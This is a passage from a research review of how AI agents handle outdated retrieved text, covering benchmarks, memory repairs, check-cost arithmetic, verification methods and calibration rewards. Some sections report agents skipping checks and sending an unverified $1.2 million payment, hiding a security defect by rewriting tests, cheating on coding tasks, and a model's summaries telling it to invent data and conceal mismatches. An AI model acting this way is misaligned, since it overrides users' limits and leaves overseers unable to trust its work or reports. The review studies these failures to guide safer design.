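These updates count as unused even under a strict definition, because the prompt always contained the newest statement and a rule for recognising it. But the outdated values were mostly true in the real world, and the updates were absurd, such as that the capital of France is Harare or that Germany is in Africa. When the competing statement appeared, a model could go back to "Paris" because it had learned that fact in training, regardless of the order of the statements. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge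 this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names.

Murshed's experiments go some way toward that, because they use real changes and the models knew few of the current answers. When Qwen2.5 14B received one current and one outdated statement, each with its year, it answered correctly 93% or 97% of the time, depending on the order. Much of the drop in the numbered-statement test may therefore have occurred because the model's own knowledge competed with the statements. The shop's policy is not in any model's training data, so a model given both versions and their dates should score above 44.6%.

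Poikarayil and colleagues also found that retrieving more text lowered accuracy. They used keyword search on 455 statements to fill a budget of 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. As the budget grew, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 40%, 36% and then 32%. The prompt always included the newest statement and, if there was one, the outdated statement that conflicted with it. The extra text therefore made existing conflicts harder to resolve. In a larger collection of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% with 64 tokens to 58% with 512.

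Giving the model an option to abstain didn't solve the problem either. An earlier prompt encouraged it to answer "unknown" when unsure, but it was no more cautious when the evidence disagreed. On the 74 questions with an outdated rival statement, it answered "unknown" 46 times when the prompt held only the newest statement, and 38 times when the prompt held both versions and two unrelated statements.

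### Financial statements from different years

Companies often keep near-identical documents that differ only in their year. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the AI company Seekr tested this case with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. The sample is small, and Seekr ran the study itself.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
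|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

With statements from other years added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. Differences that small could partly be due to chance. The drop with a full search is much larger, although those figures cover only the questions the models answered. Seekr attributes most of this drop to the search selecting the wrong record.

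LightMem's errors came mostly from unused updates, whereas the main cause here was missed documents. The difference makes sense because a search system can often find a new remark about a user's life, but has little to help it distinguish documents that share nearly all their words and differ in a year. The shop's two policies resemble the Treasury statements in this respect.

### Changes that nobody announces

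A fact can become outdated without anyone writing that it has. In an example from Chao and colleagues, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later, the user mentions a broken leg and asks how to recover. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's answer if the user asks for a commuting plan. Their *STALE* benchmark contains 400 scenarios of this kind, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

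Half the scenarios change the old fact itself, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half change something that the old fact depends on, as in the broken leg example. Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes that it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and one is an ordinary request that depends on the change. Another model grades the answers, and its grades matched human grades 95.8% of the time.

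In the table, the percentage before each slash is for changes to the same fact, and the one after it is for indirect changes.

| System | Direct question | Question with outdated assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
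| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini scored highest among the ordinary models. It could usually recognise an outdated fact when the question drew attention to it, but it often accepted the same fact when it was a premise of the question. A customer's question such as "I have 30 days, so how do I send this back?" has the same kind of premise.

Some of these failures are debatable. The question is the latest message in the conversation, so a model might reasonably take "the user rides a bike every day" as news that the leg has healed. Some of the inferences are also weak. One example infers that a user who finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat no longer lives in Portland, but the user could equally be on holiday. Still, these objections don't explain why Gemini failed 29% of ordinary requests after a change to the same fact.

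CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype, built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scored 8.7% without it. When new information arrives, a model checks whether each related memory still holds, and the system marks the ones that don't. Answers may then rely only on the unmarked memories. This check matters because a system can find an old memory without recognizing that it needs an update. When LightMem stored new evidence, the three closest existing entries included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

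CUPMEM's lead comes mostly from rejecting outdated assumptions. It did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are probably closest to everyday use. The same team designed the prototype and the test, so the 68% result needs confirmation on other data.

### What the repairs cost

*StaleBench* tests several repairs. Murshed gave each method's top five results to a model, which then answered the 468 questions about facts that had changed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B.

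| Method | Current value ranked first | Right answers, no years shown | Right answers, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Similarity search, top two reordered by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Match the name in the question, keep every version | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Match names, overwrite old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two methods put the same statement first for every question, but without years their accuracy differed by 65.6 points (29.5 points for GLM-4.6). They differed only in the other four results, which could include outdated versions when the method kept them all. A test that scores only the top result would rate the two methods as equal.

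Reordering by date nearly doubled how often the current value came first, but it made Qwen's answers worse. Qwen tended to follow whichever statement came last, and this order left outdated statements nearer the question. Reversing the order raised accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%. Without years in the prompt, Qwen had no reliable way to identify the current statement, so these results measure its sensitivity to order more than its ability to recognise outdated text.

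Showing the year adds almost no overhead and removed most of the problem, but the years have to be correct. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, the reordering method put the current value first for only 48.4% of questions. Even with correct dates, its success rate was only 53.3% for facts that had three or more versions.

Overwriting reduced the number of stored statements from 995 to 467, but software must first recognise that "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" replaces "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe". Exact name matching during storage put the current value first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A matcher that tolerates such differences raised this to 71.4%, or to 83.1% when Murshed also applied it to the question. Those two figures somewhat overstate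 the matcher's ability, because it had a list of exactly the people and organisations that the questions would mention.

Overwriting also works only if updates arrive in order. When the old version arrived after the new one for a quarter of the facts, exact matching fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Overwriting had removed the newer statements, so the store no longer contained a conflict that could reveal the error. Overwriting only when the incoming statement has a newer date avoids this, but again requires correct dates.

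Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti marked many outdated facts as invalid, but its default search returned them anyway. Qwen answered 59.3% of the questions correctly from those results, and 89.3% when Murshed ranked the valid facts first. An older release of Mem0 replaced outdated memories, while a newer release only added new ones. Murshed also reconstructed ERASE, a method that asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete related facts whenever a new one arrives. Accuracy was 98.0% when GLM-4.6 made these decisions and 86.7% when Qwen made them. With Qwen, no version of 13.3% of the facts appeared in the results, because the model had deleted facts that the new statement didn't concern.

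Deletion can lose useful information even when the software removes the right version. *PACMI* (2026), a later proposal for managing agents' memories, points out that a stale memory may still be valid as a historical record. A customer who bought a jacket before the policy changed may still be entitled to 30 days, and an agent can't establish that from a memory store that holds only the 14-day version.

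## Do agents check before they act, and what happens when they do not?

If a shop's agent only answers questions, an outdated returns policy leads to a wrong answer, which the customer or an employee can still question. If the agent can also issue refunds, it may pay out money because of the same policy. It may then mark the order as returned, add the item to the stock count and email a confirmation, all on the assumption that the refund was correct. An employee who opens the order later sees the refund but not the policy passage that led to it.

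The risk also grows with the number of actions. If an agent takes ten actions, each relying on a separate passage with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one passage is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Conflicting evidence doesn't reliably make an agent check more. GPT-5 made hardly any extra searches when Shah and Ozgur added a false article that contradicted its other sources.

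### When a check pays

The simple rule for when a check pays, *p* × *L* > *c*, leaves out the cost of dealing with warnings, some of which are false alarms. For the refund agent, *p* is the chance *s* that the policy is stale times the chance *d* that a second search would reveal this. *L* is the loss from a wrong refund and *c* the cost of the search. If a share *w* of searches raises a warning, and each warning costs *F* because an employee has to look into it, the search pays if

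$$s\,d\,L > c + w\,F$$

Suppose 5% of policies are stale, and the search flags 80% of those but also 5% of the current ones. Then *w*, the share of searches that produce a warning, is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%. Say a wrong refund costs $80 because the shop can't resell the jacket, a search costs a cent, and an employee's time costs $4 per warning. On average, each search prevents $3.20 in losses and costs 36 cents, including the employee's time.

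Having an employee approve each refund would cost $4 and prevent at most 0.05 × $80 = $4 in losses, so it would break even at best. For a $20 scarf, the search is still worth its cost, but the employee's approval is not.

The agent has to estimate *s*, the chance that the policy is stale, and overconfidence does harm by making that estimate too low. An agent that put *s* at one in a thousand would expect the search to save about 6 cents and cost about 21, so it would skip the search.

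Some requests need no check. A customer who received the jacket 5 days ago can return it under either policy, and one who received it 40 days ago can't return it under either. The check matters only if the jacket arrived 15 to 30 days ago. An agent that has seen only the old policy doesn't know where that range begins, but it could reasonably guess that almost any shop would still accept a return on day 5.

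A single check can also save far more than one refund, because a stale policy affects every customer until someone removes it. If 40 customers would receive wrong refunds before then, an agent that found and reported the error on the first request could prevent the entire $3,200 loss.

### Looking for reasons an action is wrong

An agent can check its work and still miss an error if it looks only for supporting evidence. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

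The BlackSwan system intervenes whenever an agent proposes an action that would change something. The model first predicts what the action should accomplish. Before gathering new evidence, it also lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It then checks each possibility against what it has already read or through further read-only look-ups. If the evidence confirms any of them, the agent has to draft a different action.

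The main benchmark was AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps in which agents carry out users' requests. A task counts as completed only if the result passes every automated test, including tests for unwanted changes. The table shows how many of the 417 harder tasks Qwen3.5-27B completed, with and without its reasoning mode.

| Method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 58.4% | 48.0% |
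| Study a playbook from practice tasks | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| Look for evidence that the action is right (ACCORD) | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Look for evidence that the action is wrong (BlackSwan) | 84.7% | 81.5% |

With reasoning, the agent that acted at once failed 41.6% of the tasks, and BlackSwan failed 15.3%, nearly two-thirds fewer. BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD may be smaller than the table suggests, because Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its published description, and its creators had reported 69.8%.

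Having the agent ask "how could this be wrong?" instead of looking for support raised its success rate from 76.0% to 81.6% when it had to list its doubts before testing any of them. When it raised and tested doubts together, the same change had almost no effect (72.6% to 72.7%). Oh and colleagues argue that a model doing both at once tends to raise only doubts that look easy to settle.

The most common error for every agent was to leave out a change that the task required. BlackSwan left out 16.1 required changes per 100 tasks, against 24.9 for ACCORD, even though a check on proposed actions seems badly suited to catching an action that was never proposed. The last chance to notice an omission is the step that ends the task. BlackSwan blocked that step in 20.7% of the tasks that went on to fail and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD blocked it in 1.8% and 4.1% respectively, so its blocks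 at that step did not predict failure. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks read anything from the app where the error lay.

On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the agent that acted immediately, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. If a task costs 20 cents without checks, the highest multiple adds $1.68, and a 26-point rise in success repays that if a failed task costs more than about $6.40. When the rise is smaller, failures must cost more to justify the checks. On the harder tasks, for example, BlackSwan raised GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate only from 77.5% to 83.5%.

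AppWorld didn't test outdated policies, but "this policy may have been replaced" is the kind of suspicion BlackSwan calls for. If a search then turned up the 14-day version, the system would block the refund. If the search could neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion, BlackSwan's rules would let the refund go ahead. BlackSwan therefore mainly helps agents that have something to check against but wouldn't otherwise have checked. A shop could instead send refunds with unresolved suspicions to an employee.

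### When a stored note switches the check off

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, show how an agent can learn to skip checks from a reasonable request. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave the agent that note in a new session with a simulated high-stakes task. A model rated the stakes out of ten, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

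Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took an unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified. By the rule above, checking that payment would be worthwhile even if the chance of an error were tiny.

When a user has asked an agent to limit interruptions, an agent that doesn't ask the user questions is arguably doing what the user wanted. But in a third of the scenarios, the agent could have found the problem without asking the user. On the coding tasks of this kind, Sonnet skipped the check 66% of the time.

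Much of the damage occurred when the agents wrote the notes. One of Sonnet's notes recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model grading 599 notes rated 93% of them broader than the original instruction. Liang and colleagues describe the loss with a simple case. Let *c*₀ be the situation in which acting without a check is right, and *x* the situation the agent is in now. If the note keeps the rule but drops the condition, an agent that follows it to the letter acts wrongly with probability

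$$P(x\neq c_0)$$

The note resembles a policy excerpt that is missing the line about which orders it covers. Keeping the full raw transcript helped, but these two models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of trials.

In a second experiment, agents first made ten repairs in which the code was right and the proper fix was to update an outdated test. They then met the reverse case, in which the test was right and the code was broken. One piece of code gave administrator rights to any role it didn't recognise. Agents with notes from the earlier repairs hid this defect in 33 of 60 trials, usually by changing the test to expect the faulty result. Agents without notes hid it in none of 15 trials. In this experiment, the form of the memory made a large difference for Sonnet 5, which hid defects in 82.3% of all such trials with its own notes and 0.8% with the raw transcripts.

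Stronger models were not consistently safer. On coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, test-repair notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. But after users had complained that feedback was too soft, Fable 5's notes led it to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harmful effects, and most of the models come from one company. The software also loaded the note every time, whereas an agent that had to search its memory might not retrieve a note about deleting files when handling a payment.

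### Acting on another model's summary

In a longer pipeline, an agent may act on another model's summary. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 600 documents from the 100 largest US companies, half sections of quarterly filings and half transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy).

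A model may judge the same document differently when it reads it again, so the study measured that too. The table shows how often the judgment differed from the one based on the full document, averaged over the two models.

| What the model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
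| The best-supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

*Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) gives higher figures for a plain rerun, about 11% and 9%, but these are for Gemini alone, so the averages imply only 2% to 3% for Claude. With summaries, Gemini's judgment changed for 33.0% of filings and 23.9% of calls, about three times its rerun rate. Claude's changed for 29.9% and 25.9%, about ten times its rerun rate. A change could be from neutral to bullish, so these figures don't mean that a third of "buy" recommendations became "sell".

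An accurate summary of a filing could still change the judgment by leaving out context. Context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting news, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the judgment, this restored the original judgment in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%. The missing context therefore explains some of the changes but probably not most of them.

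The best evidence that summaries make judgments worse, rather than just different, comes from a trial in a commercial forecasting product. Ordinary summaries lowered the correlation between predicted and actual returns by about an eighth compared with full documents, while summaries chosen using the audit in the table's last row raised it by 8.3%.

The second model can't detect a missing caveat in a summary that reads as complete. People may miss it too, because Klement points out that no human checks the output of every step in such a workflow.

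During a long task, an agent may also act on its own summary of its earlier work. Ball (2026), in *This Week in AI Docs*, describes a September report from OpenAI in which some of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries included instructions to invent missing historical data and to hide mismatches between versions of a source. OpenAI cautions that these individual cases don't show how common the behaviour is.

### Code written for an older version

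To use a function from elsewhere in a project, a programming agent needs to know which inputs (arguments) it takes, but the search index it retrieves from may still hold an old version. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 functions whose arguments had changed in five widely used Python projects and asked two models to write code that called each one.

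| Version in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: outdated / correct calls | GPT-4.1 mini: outdated / correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 / 17 | 0 / 15 |
| Outdated | 15 / 0 | 13 / 1 |
| None | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The models gave hardly any correct answers without retrieved code, so the outdated version barely lowered that number, but it changed the kind of error they made. Models without retrieved code wrote calls that matched neither version, while those given the old code wrote calls that had been right before the change, which a reviewer could easily approve.

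When the prompt included both versions, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini. The totals were the same whichever version came first, which is consistent with the small order effects in other tests that put all the text in the prompt.

Weng and colleagues describe the result for models given only the outdated version as an upper bound. The prompt told the models to use the retrieved code and did not indicate its age. The sample is small, neither model is near the frontier, and the researchers compared the calls with expected patterns instead of running them.

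An agent would probably have caught many of the outdated calls by simply running its code. In 22 of the 28, the model left out a new argument that the current function needs, and Python normally stops with an error when a required argument is missing. A refund tool gives no such error, because an $80 payment goes through under either policy.

### Errors in deployed systems

Companies rarely disclose what text their systems had retrieved before an error. Amazon was unusual in naming an outdated internal wiki as part of the cause of an error. In three cases involving airlines, the role of retrieved text is unknown or only suspected.

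*Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026) reports that American Airlines' rebooking system has moved passengers off flights they could still have caught, with no human checking its work. There is no known link to retrieved text, and the system may simply have misjudged whether passengers would make their flights.

In the second case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets on that basis. Skift (2024) reported that the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on these fares, which ruled out applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation in 2024.

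The chatbot's advice could have come from a stale passage or been invented. The tribunal noted that Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot this was. The link shows that the system could point to the right page, but doesn't show that a model had read it. The company bears the loss in either case. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invent. This raises *L* in the rule for when to check.

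In the third case, a United Airlines customer asked the company's chatbot how long a $200 travel credit would last, and it told her five years. Within weeks, United warned her by email that the credit would expire on September 27, 2026. By her account, the company said the limit was one year. NBC 5 Chicago first reported the story on September 16, and Ball summarises it. United told the station that its bot had given "the wrong information for her situation", and that the expiry date depends on how the customer received the funds. It later sent her a $200 travel certificate.

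Going by United's explanation, the chatbot may have retrieved a passage that was correct for another kind of credit, or one that was missing the line about which credits it covered. But United hasn't said what the chatbot retrieved, or whether it retrieved anything, so this remains a suspicion.

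## What makes agents less overconfident about retrieved text?

Developers can change how a model learns to report confidence, which text reaches it, or what it does with that text before answering. Studies of the first approach measure calibration directly. Most studies of the other two count correct answers, so they can show that a model makes fewer errors, but not that it has become less sure of the errors it still makes.

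### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a search agent for right answers alone, so the agent loses nothing by reporting 95% confidence every time. Xuan and colleagues made the agent report a confidence *q* with each answer and used it in the reward:

$$R_{\text{right}}=1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr),\qquad R_{\text{wrong}}=-\beta_2\,q^2$$

The positive numbers β₁ and β₂ set how much the confidence counts. If both are 1, an answer at 90% confidence scores 1.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. At 20% confidence, it scores 1.36 if right and −0.04 if wrong.

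To find the confidence that pays best, let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$E(q)=p\bigl[1+\beta_1(1-(1-q)^2)\bigr]-(1-p)\,\beta_2\,q^2$$

Its slope with respect to *q* is 2β₁*p*(1 − *q*) − 2β₂(1 − *p*)*q*. The slope falls steadily as *q* rises, so the reward peaks where the slope is zero:

$$q^{*}=\frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

When β₁ = β₂, the weights cancel and *q*\* = *p*, so the agent does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent that was right half the time would do best by reporting 33% confidence.

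A simpler reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and result, as in the Brier score. It also peaks at *q* = *p*, but it has what Xuan and colleagues call the "safe failure" loophole. At 0% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0, the same as a right one.

Substituting *q* = *p* into each formula gives a best expected reward of *p*² for the plain Brier reward and *p* + β*p*² for the new one (taking both weights as β). Suppose the agent could raise its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 5% to 10%. This would raise the expected Brier reward by 0.0075 and the new one by at least 0.05. An agent trained on the Brier reward can therefore do nearly as well by admitting ignorance as by learning to answer hard questions.

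The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Plain Brier | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier with one-third weight on confidence | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| New reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The plain Brier reward produced by far the best calibration but roughly halved accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5-7B, however, improved in accuracy from 61.1% to 65.2% on the same question set, though it fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, which it hadn't trained on.

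The last two rows are nearly the same because, with equal weights, the new reward is a rescaled Brier reward with less weight on confidence. Dividing it by 1 + β gives 1 − λ(1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −λ*q*² for a wrong one, where λ = β/(1 + β). Setting β = 0.5 gives exactly the one-third version. So the new formula matters less than making a right answer worth clearly more than a well-calibrated wrong one.

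An ECE of 0.303 is still poor. With 45.5% accuracy, the agent's average confidence could be as high as 76%, compared with up to 96% before. The improvement was larger on SimpleQA-verified, where ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.441 to 0.150 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.287 to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each case. Rescaling the original agent's confidence after training takes much less compute, but it lowered the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions only from 0.528 to 0.500.

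The agents trained with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so live web search was a fair test of whether the training would carry over. Accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary agents' for all three models, and Xuan and colleagues report that calibration also improved with live search. The method requires a reinforcement-learning run, access to the model's parameters and questions with known answers. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether a frontier agent would respond the same way.

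### Rules for bad passages

The reward gives an agent a reason to report its confidence accurately but no instructions for judging passages. Liu and colleagues wrote such instructions for NOVA, which is both their study of confidence in RAG and the training method that came out of it. They set three rules:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without them.
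- If some passages are irrelevant, it should give the same answer and confidence as if they weren't there.
- If no passage helps, it should again rely on its own knowledge.

To build the training data, the researchers gave each model HotpotQA questions, each with three passages. Some sets contained the correct passage and a contradictory one, some contained the correct passage and unhelpful ones, and some contained nothing useful. The model wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage and the set as a whole before giving an answer and its confidence in that answer.

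Software then discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the right rule. From the rest, it kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. This left about 2,000 examples for training. Because the models learned from their own responses, the method needed no stronger model as a teacher, although Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the bad passages.

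The table gives the average ECE over four question sets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of the total improvement. The written judgments also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning, both DeepSeek models were worse calibrated than with an ordinary prompt.

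The benefit carried over to passages from a real search tool, where ECE fell by 39% on average. Accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models.

### When stored knowledge is the wrong fallback

The rule for contradictory passages is the weakest of the three. It assumes that the model can't tell which passage is right, and that its own knowledge is more reliable than the passages. The second assumption suits HotpotQA fairly well because its questions cover Wikipedia facts that a model may have learned in training.

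The rule doesn't suit facts that change. In Murshed's tests, Qwen2.5 14B knew few of the current values from memory, but it nearly always gave the right one when given the old and new statements with their years. Those two statements contradict each other, so a model that followed the rule would discard nearly all of its right answers.

Falling back on its own knowledge can make a model less accurate even when every passage contains an error. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had a language model alter the passages for 2,250 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of the questions correctly with the altered passages and 44.7% with no passage. The altered passages often still contained useful evidence, which the model lost when it answered without them.

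The rule can still improve calibration. A model with no reliable memory of a fact should report low confidence, and a shop could send such cases to an employee. Liu and colleagues note that the rule may reduce confidence without correcting the answer. But a model can also be confident in an out-of-date memory. If the shop's model received both returns policies and ignored them, it might well guess the common period of 30 days.

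### Letting software choose the current version

A simpler approach is to resolve the conflict before the model answers, by adding dates to passages or removing superseded ones. This works well when the records are correct, and it can be fast. The filter in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) drops superseded facts by a fixed rule, without calling a model. Retrieval takes about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for systems that use a model to rerank or verify the results.

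Tests of such filters can easily overstate how well ordinary systems perform in comparison. If an old passage contains a word like "deprecated", an ordinary system can tell that the passage is old without tracking versions. Removing a marker of this kind from an earlier benchmark lowered the accuracy of ordinary systems by up to 14 points.

A model may pick the wrong record even when the prompt includes version numbers. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) use numbered facts, with a prompt stating that higher numbers are newer, and split the job between a model and a line of code. The model lists every retrieved fact that matches the question, with its number, and the code then picks the one with the highest number.

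The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 400 questions, 100 from each of four collections. All three methods received the same ten search results.

| Method | All four collections | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists matches, then model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists matches, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The middle row shows that the model was good at tracking freshness once it had a clean list, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (2026). Code added only 2 points on average and none in the largest collection. Nearly all of the improvement came with the change to listing the matches first. A setting that makes the model's output less random changed at the same time and may account for some of that improvement.

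The method adds little computation, because the listing step replaces the usual answering step and the code takes almost none to run. It also makes the choice easy to inspect. But its range is narrow. On 45 questions about facts that users had updated in long chat histories, it got 26 right, compared with 29 for the direct method. A difference of three questions could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Reddy and Challaram limit their claim to questions about current values with explicit version markers.

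### When the newest record is wrong

A rule that picks the newest record doesn't check whether that record is true. *MemTxn* (2026) uses such a rule for agents' memories and states that it "does not establish semantic truth". If someone at the shop mistypes 14 days as 41 in the new policy, the rule will pick 41.

*MoM* (2026) makes this kind of mistake reversible. Its example is a runner who told an assistant that their best time over 5 kilometres was 27:12, and later mentioned in passing that they had beaten their record of 25:50. A search for the record tends to return the older message because it states the time as a plain fact. *MoM* stores 25:50 as the current value and keeps 27:12 as a superseded one, with its source and what it replaced. The agent normally reads only the current value. If the update turns out to be a mistake, the old value can be restored.

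Models seem to answer more accurately when memory keeps the current value separate from its history. Murshed tested LangMem, a memory system that uses a model to update stored facts. When GLM-4.6 made the updates, it merged old and new values into short chronologies, and Qwen2.5 14B then answered 61.3% of questions correctly. When Qwen made the updates itself and mostly kept single values, it answered 83.3% correctly.

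### Trusting passages that agree

For passages from unrelated websites, where version numbers don't help, *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each passage's credibility from its agreement with the others. It compares the passages' vectors and assumes that an unseen "true" document lies among them. A passage close to most of the others is probably close to the true document as well.

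Let δᵢⱼ be the squared distance between passages *i* and *j*, and *e*ᵢ the expected squared distance from passage *i* to the true document. If the passages' errors are independent, then δᵢⱼ = *e*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ. Three passages give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$e_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\delta_{ij}+\delta_{ik}-\delta_{jk}\bigr)$$

The credibility score is 1/*e*ᵢ. The system can give the model a label of low, medium or high credibility for each passage, or it can directly scale the model's attention to the passage.

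The results were mostly positive but inconsistent. With credibility labels in the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA and from 59.7% to 64.3% on Natural Questions. Gemma 7B's rose from 42.7% to 73.8% on Natural Questions but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA. The method needs no labelled data, but the version with credibility labels runs the language model once for each embedding model and then chooses among the answers.

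Copies break the assumption of independent errors. Suppose the shop's old 30-day policy appears word for word on a help page and in a staff manual, and the new 14-day policy appears once. The two copies are at distance 0 from each other and at some distance *d* from the 14-day policy. The formula gives each copy an error of ½(0 + *d* − *d*) = 0, which means unlimited credibility. It gives the 14-day policy an error of ½(*d* + *d* − 0) = *d*, the largest of the three.

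Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the passages are unreliable, but argue that this is rare. It may be rare on the web as a whole, but it seems much more likely in a company's files, where old copies of a policy can outnumber the new one.

### Making the model examine the conflict

Two well-known extensions of RAG assess the retrieved text. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model to decide when to search and to write markers that assess the results. Corrective RAG, which Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate evaluator to classify the retrieved text as correct, ambiguous or incorrect before the model answers.

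Later work has tested these ideas only in part. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt that imitates Self-RAG's markers, and it raised accuracy on altered passages from 63.0% to 67.0%, but this didn't test the trained system. They also describe Corrective RAG but didn't test it. Adila and colleagues object that Corrective RAG doesn't directly assess credibility, and Liu and colleagues say that Self-RAG aims at right answers rather than well-calibrated confidence.

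Chen and colleagues' own method, Context-Driven Decomposition, prompts the model to go through five steps:

1. Work out the answer that the passage implies.
2. Give the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the claim responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Settle the conflict and answer.

The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the altered passages.

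| Alteration | Ordinary RAG | Prompt that warns of conflicts | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
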